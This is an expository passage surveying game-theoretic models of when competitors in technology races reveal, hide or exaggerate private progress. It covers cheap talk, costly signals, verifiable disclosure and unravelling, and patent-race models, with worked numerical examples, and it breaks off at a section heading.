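# Revealing, hiding and exaggerating progress in technology races

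## Cheap talk, costly signals and proof: the basic ideas

A technology race is a contest in which being first, or ahead, with a technology is worth much more than being second. Drug companies race for patents, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to put satellites and then people into space, and AI companies race to build more capable models. The competitors mostly work in private. Each knows roughly how far it has got, but must guess at its rivals' progress from what they publish, whom they hire and what they buy. Progress that rivals cannot observe is usually called private progress.

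Suppose that two competitors are in a race and neither knows whether it is the leader, which is ahead, or the follower, which is behind. One of them gets a good result. It can reveal the result, hide it or exaggerate its progress. A claim with nothing behind it is a bluff. It can also stay vague on purpose to keep its rival guessing, which is called strategic ambiguity. Its best choice depends on how the rival would react. News of a lead might push the rival out of the race (deterrence) or make it work harder (provocation), and the technical details might help it catch up (spillover). These effects all depend on the rival believing the news, and it has reason to doubt what a competitor says about its own progress, because the competitor has a stake in what the rival believes.

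Economists worked out most of the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s with sellers, job applicants and company managers in mind, but the same structure applies to laboratories and governments. A sender knows something, an audience has to estimate it, and the sender cares about the estimate. Here, x is the sender's progress, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (finished), and to the audience, every value is equally likely. Without other information, the audience therefore estimates x at 0.5.

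### Talk that costs nothing

A claim is cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Examples are a company spokesman saying "Our system is nearly ready" and a minister saying that the country leads the world. Suppose each competitor wants its rivals' estimate of its progress to be as high as possible. A competitor at 0.1 then wants to be rated at 0.9 just as much as a competitor at 0.9 does. If some statement led rivals to estimate 0.9, every competitor would make it, and rivals who noticed this would return to their starting estimate of 0.5. The same is true of any other statement, so talk leaves the estimate unchanged. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It hurts an honest leader as much as anyone, because the leader has no way to convey its good news.

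Cheap talk conveys more information when the two sides' interests partly align. The standard account is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only an interval in which the truth lies.

Suppose, for example, that two laboratories would both lose by duplicating each other's work. The sender therefore wants its rival to have a roughly true picture, but would like to seem slightly further along than it is, with an estimate as close as possible to x + 0.1. Exact reports cannot work, because a sender at 0.5 would say 0.6, the rival would learn to subtract, and the sender would add some more. A choice of two words can work, with "early" for anything below 0.3 and "advanced" for anything above. A rival who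 hears "early" estimates 0.15, the middle of that range, and a rival who hears "advanced" estimates 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between those two estimates, so it does not mind which word it uses. Any sender below 0.3 prefers "early" and any sender above 0.3 prefers "advanced", so none has a reason to lie.

The message is crude, and the higher claim covers a range more than twice as wide as the lower one. If the sender's wish to exaggerate falls below one twelfth, a third claim becomes possible. If it rises to a quarter, only babbling is left, meaning that the messages carry no information. Rivals in a race are probably at this high end most of the time, since what one gains by seeming to be ahead, the other tends to lose.

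### Signals that a weaker competitor cannot afford

A sender whose claims are not believed can still send a costly signal by doing something that a weaker competitor would not find worth copying. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 analysis of the job market. In the summary given by Milgrom (1981) in *Good News and Bad News*, talented workers use higher education to signal their talent to employers, and the signal works because more talented workers get more education. Milgrom also mentions a case closer to a race. An established firm may set its price below the monopoly level to discourage newcomers, and the firms with the lowest costs set the lowest prices.

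In an example with invented numbers, being taken for the leader is worth 5 to either competitor. A working public demonstration costs the true leader 2 but would cost the follower 8, because the follower would have to fake most of it. The leader therefore gives the demonstration and the follower does not, so the audience can tell them apart. If it cost the follower only 4, the follower would give one too, and the audience would learn nothing. A demonstration that costs both competitors the same, and is worth the same to both, doesn't help the audience tell them apart, however expensive it is.

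Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, sorted the costly signals that governments send each other by when the government bears the cost. A government sinks costs when it pays upfront for something, such as mobilizing troops, and can't recover the money whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it arranges to bear a cost only if it backs down, usually by making a public commitment that voters at home would punish it for abandoning. Technology companies can send both kinds of signal. A company sinks costs by building a factory for a product still in development, and ties its hands by signing delivery contracts that impose heavy penalties only if the product is late.

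In Fearon's model, governments never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never send one and then back down when challenged. Tying hands serves them better on average, but it also carries a greater risk of war, because a government that has made backing down more damaging to itself will sometimes fight when it would otherwise have backed down. Similarly, a competitor in a technology race may release a product before it is ready because it has promised to.

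The result about bluffing is fragile. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilization has both effects at once. The government pays for it whether or not war comes, and it raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive than before. When the model includes both effects, bluffing is possible again. A factory also has both effects, since the money is spent either way and going ahead is cheaper once the factory is built.

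Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that sinking costs and tying hands differ in when the sender pays and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these two differences gives two more mechanisms. With instalments, the sender commits itself to costs it will pay later whatever it does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. With reducible costs, the sender pays now and can recover the cost by doing what it said it would do. In Quek's experiments, low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones when they used sunk costs, tied hands or instalments, and only high costs helped. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. That is mildly encouraging for technology races, where a lot of the spending looks reducible, because a company can recover the cost of a factory if the product ships.

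The analogy is imperfect because Fearon's governments are signalling how much they care and how far they will go. A competitor in a race may want to signal that too, but its progress is a separate matter. A rich competitor can build the same factory whether or not it has good results, so heavy spending is decent evidence that it is serious but rather weak evidence that anything works.

### Proof, and what silence gives away

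The direct way to show that something works is to let others check. Verifiable disclosure means releasing information that the sender can withhold but cannot falsify. The weight of a diamond is a simple example. A more elaborate one is a machine-checked proof, a mathematical proof written so that a computer program can confirm every step. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a doctor looking for patients. Outsiders can verify the doctor's medical school and number of malpractice suits, but not the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", partly because it is unclear what "best" means. Claims to lead a technology race often have the same problem.

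When proof is possible, an audience can learn from silence. Grossman gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes, each of which might hold anything from none to 100. The seller is not allowed to lie on the label but can leave it off. A buyer who sees no label can conclude that the box is empty, because if it held three apples, the seller could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

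Suppose that proof is free and that at first nobody offers any. The audience estimates x at 0.5 for every competitor, so those above 0.5 gain by showing their results. Now only the lower half is silent, so the audience cuts its estimate for them to 0.25, and those above 0.25 show their results too. The estimate then falls to 0.125, and the process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the audience takes silence to mean zero. Even competitors with mediocre results publish them, because silence would make them look worse.

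Milgrom proved the same thing for a salesman who may report or conceal any of his data but may not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal all his data, so he will never accept an estimate below the truth. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high. They are therefore all exactly right, and the salesman has hidden nothing that matters. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, an attitude Milgrom calls extreme skepticism.

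That attitude depends on knowing what is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that the model in effect allows the buyer to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is a lot to ask. He also analysed the case where the buyer can take in only a few of many facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman picks the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. A sensible reader might treat a table of test scores in a company's announcement the same way.

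When nobody can check quality directly, a guarantee can sometimes substitute for proof. Grossman observed that it is hard to verify how well a car was built but easy to verify whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay if it does. Buyers in his model treat anything short of a full warranty as an attempt to mislead them. A warranty closely resembles tying hands, because the promise costs the seller little if the car is good and a great deal if it is bad.

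### Why unravelling stops short

Real competitors withhold a lot of information, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong. The simplest candidate is the assumption that disclosure is free. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model. Producing or certifying the proof may cost money, or the information may be proprietary. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines information as proprietary if releasing it lowers the present value of the firm's own cash flows. In a race, the obvious reason for such a loss is spillover.

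Call the cost k. The sender's payoff is the audience's estimate of x, less k if it discloses. There will be a dividing line T, with everyone above it disclosing and everyone below it silent. To find T, follow the method that Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, lays out for the general case, and look at a competitor exactly on the line, for whom the two choices must be equally good. If it discloses, it gets T − k. If it stays silent, it gets the audience's estimate of a silent competitor, which is the average of everyone between 0 and T, or T/2. So

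T − k = T/2, and therefore T = 2k.

With k = 0.1, the threshold for disclosing is 0.2. The bottom fifth of competitors stay silent, and the audience assumes each is at 0.1. A competitor at 0.15 stays silent because that gets it 0.1, while proving its progress would net only 0.05. A competitor at 0.3 discloses and nets 0.2. Unravelling still begins as before. If everyone starts out silent, those above 0.6 are the first to gain by disclosing, then those above 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.25. The threshold keeps falling towards 0.2 in ever smaller steps but never passes it. Doubling the disclosure cost doubles the silent share. At k = 0.5 nobody discloses, since even a competitor that has finished would net only 0.5, which the audience already assumes of those who stay silent.

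Here, the weak hide their progress. A moderate cost of disclosure gives a leader no reason to hide, because the leader has the most to lose if the audience mistakes it for one of those who stay silent. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports a later result of Verrecchia's that the threshold for disclosure falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more.

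Smith also points out that disclosure is wasteful for competitors as a group. The audience's estimates average 0.5 whether or not anyone discloses, so the group gains nothing from disclosure but still pays for it. With k = 0.1, four fifths of competitors pay, and the average loss across the whole group is 0.08. Each competitor would therefore agree never to disclose if asked before learning its own x, but would want to break the agreement if x turned out to be high.

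Smith also reports a common criticism, that the model gives every firm the same disclosure cost. This criticism is serious for a race, because a full account of a large advance surely helps a rival more than a full account of a small one. The cost of disclosure should therefore rise with x, and if it rises steeply enough, the leader may have reason to hide its progress after all.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the harder question of why managers also withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not change the firm's future earnings. Dye's answer, as Smith presents it, is that the audience is not sure whether the manager has any information. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who knows nothing.

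Suppose disclosure is free, but a competitor has a one-in-four chance of having no result to report, perhaps because the experiment is still running. Solving Smith's equation for a uniform x puts the dividing line at one third. Half of the silent competitors then have no result, and the audience's best guess for them is 0.5. The other half have results below one third, averaging one sixth. The average across both groups is one third, which is what a competitor on the line could prove, so it gains nothing by speaking. Even if the chance of having no result is only one in a hundred, the bottom eleventh of competitors with results can still stay silent.

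The best explanation depends on the case. Smith suggests that disclosure costs are the likelier reason for silence when managers obviously have the information. Dye's account suits clinical trials, because outsiders do not know when the results arrive. It also seems to suit secret weapons programmes and unreleased AI models, at least when rivals do not know whether there is anything to ask about. Neither account covers everything that companies do. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that managers volunteer bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain. In those models, managers care only about today's share price, but a reputation for candour or the fear of a lawsuit may matter more to them.

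### When a leader would rather look weak

Unravelling also needs a sender who always wants a higher estimate. That is natural for someone selling apples, but much less so for a competitor in a race. If news of a lead would bring the follower more money and staff, the leader is better off looking weak. According to Smith, perhaps the most important condition in the research on disclosure between rivals is whether good news for a firm is good or bad news for its competitors. Firms want to publish news that leads competitors to produce less, and unravelling follows, but they tend to keep quiet about news that leads competitors to produce more. Smith's slides list significant progress in developing a technology as news that discourages competitors. It may do so, but it could also give a rival a reason to hurry.

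It is easier to look weak than to look strong. A competitor can prove that it has made at least a certain amount of progress, but it can hardly prove that it has made no more. In Anton and Yao's (2003) model of patenting, in *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, a firm can disclose less than it knows but never more, and the patent office cannot detect what the firm has withheld. A rival may even interpret silence as a sign of strength. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, models a two-stage research race. When competition is strong and development costs are moderate, the follower assumes that a silent leader is continuing, so the leader would gain nothing by publishing.

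Suppose, on the same scale of x, that disclosure is free and nobody doubts that everyone has results, but competitors above 0.8 stay silent to avoid alarming anyone. All the others still want to look as strong as they can. Competitors with poor results can now hide among those with excellent results, and the dividing line settles at about 0.43, with everyone below it silent and everyone between it and 0.8 disclosing. A rival's best estimate of a silent competitor's position is also about 0.43, a little below average, but nearly a third of silent competitors are above 0.8 and have almost finished.

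## The case for revealing progress to make rivals give up

A follower in a race must repeatedly decide whether to keep funding its effort. It can't recover the money it has already spent, so the decision depends on the remaining cost and the profit from finishing, which will be smaller if the leader also finishes. A leader may therefore make the follower quit by convincing it that the leader will finish. Publishing a good result is one way to do this, although the follower can also learn from the result.

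Boeing's 7E7 Dreamliner may be an example. As Gill recounts, Boeing announced the concept in December 2002, with entry into service due in 2008. The next month, Boeing said in a press release that the plane's new development designation signalled the company's commitment to building it. In June 2003 Boeing disclosed that most of the primary structure, including the wing and fuselage, would be made of composite materials, so any rival could study that technical choice.

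### A race in two stages

Gill's model (2004, revised 2008) describes the trade-off between discouraging a rival and helping it. Two firms have each paid to enter a race. In the research stage, each firm gets an intermediate result x, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and is worth nothing on its own. Developing that result into a product costs c, and the product's value is equally likely to be anywhere from x to 1. A firm with a result of 0.6 can therefore expect a product worth 0.8 on average. If only one firm finishes, it earns the full value of its product. If both finish, each earns only a fraction α of its product's value, so a lower α means fiercer competition. α can also represent each firm's chance of winning a disputed patent.

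The leader gets its result first, and only the leader knows how good it is. It then decides whether to continue and whether to disclose the result. It can't exaggerate, because it can certify only the exact truth. The follower sees any disclosure but not whether the leader has continued. It then gets its own result and either pays c to continue or quits. If the leader has disclosed a better result than the follower's, spillover closes a fraction s of the gap. With s = 0.25, a disclosed result of 0.6 moves a follower at 0.2 up to 0.3.

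Disclosure also costs the leader a small fee. Gill mentions a journal called *Research Disclosure*, which charged $120 a page. A leader that was about to quit would gain nothing by discouraging the follower, so it wouldn't pay even $120, and the follower can conclude that any leader that publishes is continuing. This inference is less reliable outside the model, because a firm that has abandoned a project may still want to scare rivals away from it, for instance to protect an older product.

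### When the follower quits

Suppose that c = 0.3 and α = 0.5. A follower that is sure the leader is continuing expects to earn half the value of its own product, or 0.5 × (1 + x)/2. This covers the development cost only if

x ≥ 2c/α − 1 = 0.2.

A fifth of followers have results below 0.2, and they quit. A follower that is sure the leader has quit never quits itself, because even the worst result leads to a product worth 0.5 on average. If the follower is unsure, the result below which it quits depends on how likely it thinks the leader is to continue. With these numbers, even the weakest follower stays unless it thinks the leader is more than 80 per cent likely to continue.

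Now suppose that the follower always takes silence to mean that the leader has quit, so silence deters nobody. This assumption fixes the follower's beliefs, so it doesn't give the full equilibrium, but it isolates the effect of disclosure. If the leader reveals a result of 0.1, every follower below 0.2 quits, because learning from a result of 0.1 can't bring anyone up to 0.2. If the leader reveals 0.6 and s = 0.25, a follower whose own result is y can work from 0.75y + 0.15. That reaches 0.2 when y is about 0.07, so only 7 per cent of followers quit. If the leader reveals 0.9, even a follower with a result of 0 can work from 0.225, so nobody quits.

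Better results deter fewer followers in this model because the follower cares only whether the leader will finish, not how good the leader's product will be. An excellent result is therefore no more discouraging than a poor one, but it is much more useful to the follower. Gill concedes that the loss from competition would more realistically depend on how close the two products are, but found that version intractable. In a race where the better product takes nearly the whole market, a strong result would probably discourage more followers, and the leader would have more reason to publish its best work than it does in this model.

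### What the follower infers from silence

With c = 0.3 and α = 0.5, a sophisticated follower would infer that a silent leader is probably continuing. A leader with the worst possible result has a product that will be worth 0.5 on average. If the follower expects the leader to continue, there is a one-in-five chance that the follower quits and the leader keeps the full value. Otherwise the leader keeps half. On average it keeps 60 per cent of 0.5, or 0.3, which just covers the cost. A leader with any better result expects to earn more, so every leader continues.

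The follower can work this out too, so a fifth of followers quit without any announcement. Publishing a result of 0.6 would now be a mistake, because it would cut the share who quit from 20 per cent to 7 per cent. The leader keeps its result secret and still gets all the deterrence it would have got from disclosure. The same holds whenever α is at most one half and c lies between α/2 and one half. In some of these races, Gill also finds equilibria in which the leader always publishes, because the follower would take silence as a sign that the leader had quit. Gill dismisses that belief as arbitrary. Those equilibria don't exist when the spillover is 0.25, as in the example.

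The 2008 version treats the race as a patent contest. Gill argues that two firms developing the same thing waste effort, and that a patent office can change the share of followers who drop out by changing how readily it grants a disputed patent.

If development costs even less (c ≤ α/2), both firms continue regardless of their results. Disclosure could only help the follower, so the leader again reveals nothing.

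### Where disclosure does pay

The leader has a reason to publish only if silence would leave the follower in doubt about whether the leader was continuing. Expensive development can create that doubt. Suppose c = 0.6 and α = 0.4. A leader with a result below 0.2 quits, because it would lose money even with the market to itself. A leader with a better result continues and publishes. The follower then knows that it can earn at most 0.4, even with a perfect result, so it quits. Spillovers don't matter, because the follower would quit however much technical help it got. This is the best case for disclosure in the model, and it arises whenever c is above one half and at least as large as α.

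Even so, the leader may not need to publish. When α is at most one half, there is a second equilibrium in which no leader discloses anything. In the example, the follower thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a silent leader is continuing. A perfect result would then earn the follower 0.52 on average, less than the cost of 0.6, so it quits anyway. The model does not determine which equilibrium two real firms would be in. That depends on what the follower has learned to expect from a silent leader.

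Hiding very good results becomes worthwhile when competition is weaker, with α above one half and c between α/2 and α. Solving Gill's equations for c = 0.4, α = 0.6 and s = 0.5 shows that the leader quits if its result is below about 0.09, publishes if it is between 0.09 and 0.45, and continues in silence if it is higher. A silent leader is therefore either very weak and has quit, or strong and is continuing. Strong leaders are far more common, so a follower that hears nothing puts the chance that the leader is continuing at about 86 per cent and quits if its own result is below 0.22.

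A leader at 0.3 gains by publishing, because knowing the leader's progress for certain raises the follower's cut-off from 0.22 to 0.33. A leader at 0.6 would lose by publishing, because the follower would also learn so much from the result that its cut-off would fall to about 0.07. If the spillover is only 0.25, the leader publishes every result above 0.09.

Fiercer competition can make a leader more willing to continue. If α falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in this example, both firms earn less when both finish, yet the leader never quits. A follower that is sure the leader is continuing now needs a result of at least 0.6 to stay, so three fifths of followers drop out. The leader's better chance of finishing alone makes up for its lower earnings when both finish.

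### Announcing a result without explaining it

A leader may be able to reduce the spillover by revealing that it has a result but not how it got there. Firms do this when they announce a patent application. The patent office doesn't publish an application until 18 months after filing, so rivals learn that the invention exists well before they can read about it. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, model this choice. The leader either has a new technology and a pending patent, or has neither. Only a leader with an application can announce one, an assumption they defend partly by pointing to the legal penalties for false claims. The follower then decides whether to pay for its own research.

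The announcement affects that decision in two opposite ways. It makes success less valuable to the follower, because catching up with the leader may only save a licence fee, whereas succeeding first would bring an advantage in the market. But it also makes success seem more likely, because the two firms are working on similar problems and the leader has shown that a solution exists.

Angenendt and Ganglmair illustrate the model with values under which either effect can be stronger. The follower's research costs 0.33. Success is worth 2 if the leader doesn't have the technology and 0.375 if it does, and without any news the follower considers the two equally likely. If the correlation between the two projects is 0.2, an announcement that the leader has the technology raises the follower's chance of success to 60 per cent. Its expected gain is then 0.225, which is less than the cost of the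 research, so it gives up. Without the announcement it would have expected to gain about 0.51 and would have gone ahead. If the correlation is 0.9, an announcement raises the follower's chance of success to 95 per cent and its expected gain to 0.36, so it starts research that it would otherwise have skipped. An announcement can therefore help a rival even if it has no technical content, because it shows that the problem can be solved.

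Revealing progress also affects the leader's current sales. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a follower that thinks the leader has low costs will produce less, which helps the leader. If they compete on price, the follower will cut its price, which hurts the leader. Angenendt and Ganglmair therefore expect more announcements in industries where firms compete on quantity, and in industries where firms' research has less in common.

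They tested this on 1,797 American press releases from 2015 to 2021 that announced pending patents. At least one firm made such an announcement in 35 per cent of the industries where the leader should benefit from looking strong, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Announcements were also less common where firms described their products in similar terms, which they used as a measure of how closely related the firms' research was. The pattern fits the model, but the five-point gap is small and the data don't show whether any follower gave up. Some announcements were probably meant for investors, since announcements were more common in industries with many very small firms.

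### Revealing part of an advance

Gill's leader must reveal everything or nothing, but in Anton and Yao's 2003 model the leader chooses how much of its knowledge to put into a patent that a court may later strike down. If the patent is struck down, the follower can use whatever the leader has disclosed. The leader wants to seem strong because a follower that expects a low-cost competitor will produce less, even if it doesn't quit.

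In equilibrium, the leader discloses half of its advantage. Suppose the highest possible production cost is 10 and the leader can produce at 6. It publishes enough for the follower to produce at 8, and the follower, knowing the rule, infers that the leader's cost is 6. If the leader disclosed a method for producing at 7 instead, the follower would infer a cost of 4. The leader would look stronger but face a competitor with lower costs, and in this model the two effects cancel. If the disclosure gave the follower no usable knowledge, the leader would reveal everything, as in the unravelling argument.

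In the basic model, a leader with a strong patent discloses no more than one with a weak patent, even if its chance of losing in court is tiny. If the patent holds, the follower is shut out of the market and its knowledge doesn't matter. The leader therefore decides how much to disclose by considering only the case in which the patent fails.

The size of the advance matters more in a later model, Anton and Yao's *Little patents and big secrets* (2004), in which the follower can copy a patented production method but risks paying damages. Leaders patent small improvements and disclose them fully, and the follower chooses not to copy them. With larger improvements, the leader holds some knowledge back and the follower copies what is disclosed, so the expected damages act as a kind of licence fee. When legal protection is weak, the leader keeps most of a very large advance secret.

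That last result weakens the case for disclosure. Some advances are so large that a follower would leave the market if it knew the leader's costs from the start, but it stays if it is uncertain about them at first. The leaders best placed to drive out a rival therefore don't do so by publishing. Practice may be more varied, since Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have published so much about its moving assembly line partly to show competitors how low its costs were.

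### Publishing to block a patent

A follower can also publish to stop a leader from getting a patent. Patent offices grant patents only for inventions that are new and not obvious from what is already public, and anything a firm publishes becomes public knowledge. Publishing to stop others from patenting is called defensive publication. Parchomovsky's *Publish or Perish* (2000) argued that this explains why companies publish research too minor to patent, since even a small addition to public knowledge can prevent a rival from getting a patent.

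Henkel and Pangerl (2008), in *Defensive Publishing*, give an example in which the leader has covered 90 per cent of the distance needed for a patent and the follower 50 per cent. If the follower publishes everything it has, the starting line moves up by 50 points. That leaves the leader 40 per cent of the way to a patent and the follower at zero, but the race is longer, which gives the follower more time for a lucky breakthrough. Bar (2006), in *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, modelled a race with many stages and found that firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. They do so to prolong the race, whereas Gill's leader publishes to end it.

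A change in American patent law provided a test. Under the old rules, a patent went to the first firm to invent something, so a rival couldn't block a firm by publishing after that firm had recorded the invention in its notebooks. A 2011 act gave the patent to the first inventor to file, starting with applications made in March 2013. A follower could now block the leader by publishing before the leader filed. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, found that after the act, firms published more scientific papers in the fields where they lagged, compared with their other fields and with firms that weren't behind. Examiners also rejected more applications from the lagging firms' rivals as obvious or not new.

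Patent professionals were much more doubtful. Henkel and Pangerl interviewed 44 of them at 37 companies, most of them German, and 26 of the companies used defensive publication at least occasionally. Yet none of the interviewees knew of a case in which a firm had used it to catch up in a patent race, and 26 of the 36 who gave an opinion dismissed the idea. Their most common objection was that a firm rarely knows how far along its rival is. Many also thought that a firm with a publishable intermediate result would patent it instead.

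The two findings can be reconciled. Valentine and colleagues count a firm as lagging in a field if the field makes up an unusually small share of its patents. By this measure, IBM lags in aircraft. A firm can know this about itself without knowing its position in any particular race, so their evidence supports defensive publication as a general policy in fields where a firm is weak better than it supports the carefully timed move in the models. The companies in the interviews mostly wanted to ensure that nobody could stop them from using their own inventions. Some had heard of firms hiding the publication, for instance in a small Danish farming magazine, to block patents without informing competitors, and a publication that rivals don't notice can't persuade them to give up.

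### What has to be true for rivals to quit

A leader that wants to deter its rival has to publish before the rival makes large investments, such as building a factory. In Gill's model, c is only the cost that the follower has yet to pay. In the example with c = 0.3 and α = 0.5, suppose the follower has already spent 0.2 when it learns of the leader's progress. It has only 0.1 left to spend, and even the weakest follower can expect to earn 0.25 by finishing, so no follower quits.

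Revealing progress to make a rival give up also depends on the rival losing little by quitting. Gill assumes that a firm that drops out loses only what it has already spent. If the follower lost just 0.05 more by dropping out, perhaps because customers would also abandon its other products, every follower in the example would stay. A government that fears what its rival would do with a new weapon could lose far more by quitting.

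A follower won't quit because of a claim it can't check, so the leader has to prove its progress, but the proof may also help the follower catch up. Gill notes that the size of this spillover depends partly on how much detail the leader must release to make its result certifiable. Little needs to spill over if others can check an answer without seeing the method. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a given number, without learning how the sender found them. The problem becomes severe when the only convincing evidence is a full description of the technique, because the leader then has to teach the technique to its rival.

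Also, the follower in Gill's model can only pay c or leave, so it can't respond to bad news by hiring more engineers to try to finish sooner.

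## The case for hiding a lead so that rivals do not speed up

In practice, a follower that learns it is behind can hire more people, drop a slow project for a quicker one, or copy whatever the leader has revealed. A leader that keeps quiet withholds both its technique and the news that might make the follower change its plans.

### The fall-back strategy

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) isolates the effect of news of a lead. In its model, two firms race to develop a product, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Each firm splits a fixed budget between developing the product with an old technology and researching a new one that would let it finish much faster. The paper's example is the race for covid vaccines. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used existing viral vector technology, while Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA, which needed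 more basic research first.

Suppose a firm with the new technology finishes at a rate of 4 a year, or in three months on average. With the old technology, the rate is 1 a year, or twelve months on average. A firm doing research finds the new technology at a rate of 2 a year, or in six months on average. Researching first and then using the new technology therefore takes nine months on average rather than twelve, and both firms start with research.

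One firm makes the discovery and becomes the leader. When two events each arrive at a constant rate, the chance that one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of both rates. If the follower keeps researching, it has a 2/(2 + 4) chance of making the discovery before the leader finishes, and then an even chance of winning, so it wins one race in six. If it stops researching and races to finish with the old technology, it wins 1/(1 + 4), or one in five. A follower that knows about the discovery will therefore choose the old technology, which Kim and Poggi call the fall-back strategy, and the leader wins with probability 0.80. If the leader hides the discovery and the follower keeps researching, the leader wins with probability 0.83, because the follower spends its time looking for something the leader already has.

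A follower that cannot see its rival's progress would hurt its own chances by sprinting if the rival were still researching. It would win about 47 per cent of the time by using the old technology from the start, compared with 50 per cent by doing research too. The longer it goes without news, the more it should suspect that its rival has the new technology, and after six months it should put the chance at about 39 per cent. But a rival that had the technology would probably have finished soon after discovering it, so the chance levels off and never passes 50 per cent. In this example, sprinting becomes as good as research only at 50 per cent, so the follower never switches.

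This depends on how hard the discovery is. With the other two rates fixed, firms use the fall-back strategy only if the discovery rate is between about 1.67 and 2.67 a year. Below that range, neither firm does research. Above it, the follower keeps researching even when it knows it is behind, so the news does not harm the leader. Between 1.67 and 2, a follower that hears nothing eventually moves part of its budget to the old technology as a precaution.

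A loss of three percentage points is small, but the leader would lose more if the follower could respond in ways that Kim and Poggi leave out. If the news led the follower to double its staff, so that it finished at a rate of 2 with the old technology, the leader's chance of winning would fall to 0.67. If the follower could copy the new technology for nothing, it would fall to 0.50. So the case for secrecy depends mainly on whether rivals can copy the advance or find more money, and only a little on whether they would change direction.

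### Why a large prize favours secrecy

Even a small gain from hiding can matter, because the leader in this model has an attractive alternative, which is to patent the new technology and license it to the follower. Both firms then finish at a rate of 4, so the race ends sooner and they save on running costs. The leader sets the fee as high as the follower will accept. The follower has an even chance of winning with a licence, but without one it would sprint and win one time in five, so it will pay about 0.3 of the prize. The fee and the leader's own even chance are together worth 0.8 of the prize, against 0.83 for hiding.

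Licensing saves a fixed amount in running costs, whereas a better chance of winning is worth more when the prize is larger. With these rates, and the strongest legal protection for a firm that hides, Kim and Poggi's formulas give a break-even prize of 4.75 times what a firm spends in a year. If the prize is larger than that, the leader does better by hiding than by patenting and licensing.

The legal protection matters because the follower may later make the same discovery and patent it. Prior-use rights let a firm keep using an invention it was already using in secret. The 4.75 figure assumes that a firm claiming these rights always succeeds. If it succeeds four times in five, there is an equilibrium in which both firms patent and license as long as the prize is below 12.25 times the yearly cost. If it succeeds at most two times in three, that equilibrium exists for a prize of any size.

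Secrecy slows the race, which in the example lasts an average of five and a half months if both firms hide the discovery, compared with four and a half if they share it. Governments racing for a weapon are likely to be even more secretive than these firms, because they can't sell a licence to an enemy and so lose no fee by hiding a discovery.

### Waiting for the rival to leave

A leader can sometimes make its rival quit by hiding its progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a first stage that may be impossible. A firm that solves it can publish the solution, which earns a reward but lets the rival start on the second stage too, or hide the solution and work on the second stage alone. A firm that has neither solved the first stage nor heard of a solution becomes more pessimistic that one exists and eventually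 gives up.

In their numerical example, the firms begin 80 per cent confident that the first stage is solvable, and if it is, a firm takes one unit of time on average to solve it. A firm that succeeds before time 0.103 publishes at once, because its rival will keep working for a while and might also succeed and claim half the reward. A firm that succeeds between 0.103 and 0.294 keeps the result secret. At 0.294, a firm that has not succeeded quits. It still thinks there is a 73 per cent chance that the first stage is solvable, but research is expensive and its rival may already be ahead. If the rival had published a solution just before then, the firm would have learned that the stage was solvable, received the solution and stayed in the race.

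In Gill's model, the leader publishes to make its rival quit, but the rival is unsure only about whether the leader will continue. In Song and Zhao's model, the rival is also unsure whether the problem has a solution.

In this model, hiding works only when the rival is close to giving up. If research costs a quarter as much, firms publish until time 1.346 and quit at 1.537, so the period of secrecy is just as short but comes much later. The firms can time this perfectly because they are identical and started together, whereas a real leader would have to guess when its rival would quit.

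Hidden progress can also keep rivals from rushing to patent. In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), each firm gradually improves an invention and decides when to patent it, and the first to file has an advantage. If the firms could see each other's progress, each would file early to beat the other, and they would patent much smaller advances. When progress is private, neither knows whether the other is about to file, and both wait longer. As time passes, though, they become more nervous and settle for smaller advances. Firms that expect their results to leak also file sooner.

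The rush can lead firms to end research too early. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, fitted a related model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s and estimated that the best research period for society was 43 per cent longer than the one firms chose.

In these models a firm knows when its rival has filed. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, considers firms that cannot see even a rival's decisive step, such as starting mass production, so a firm may be beaten without noticing. Bai finds that this strengthens the incentive to move first, and firms do less research before committing. A leader that wants its rivals to take their time may therefore do better to hide its progress but let them see that it has not launched yet.

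### Feigning weakness

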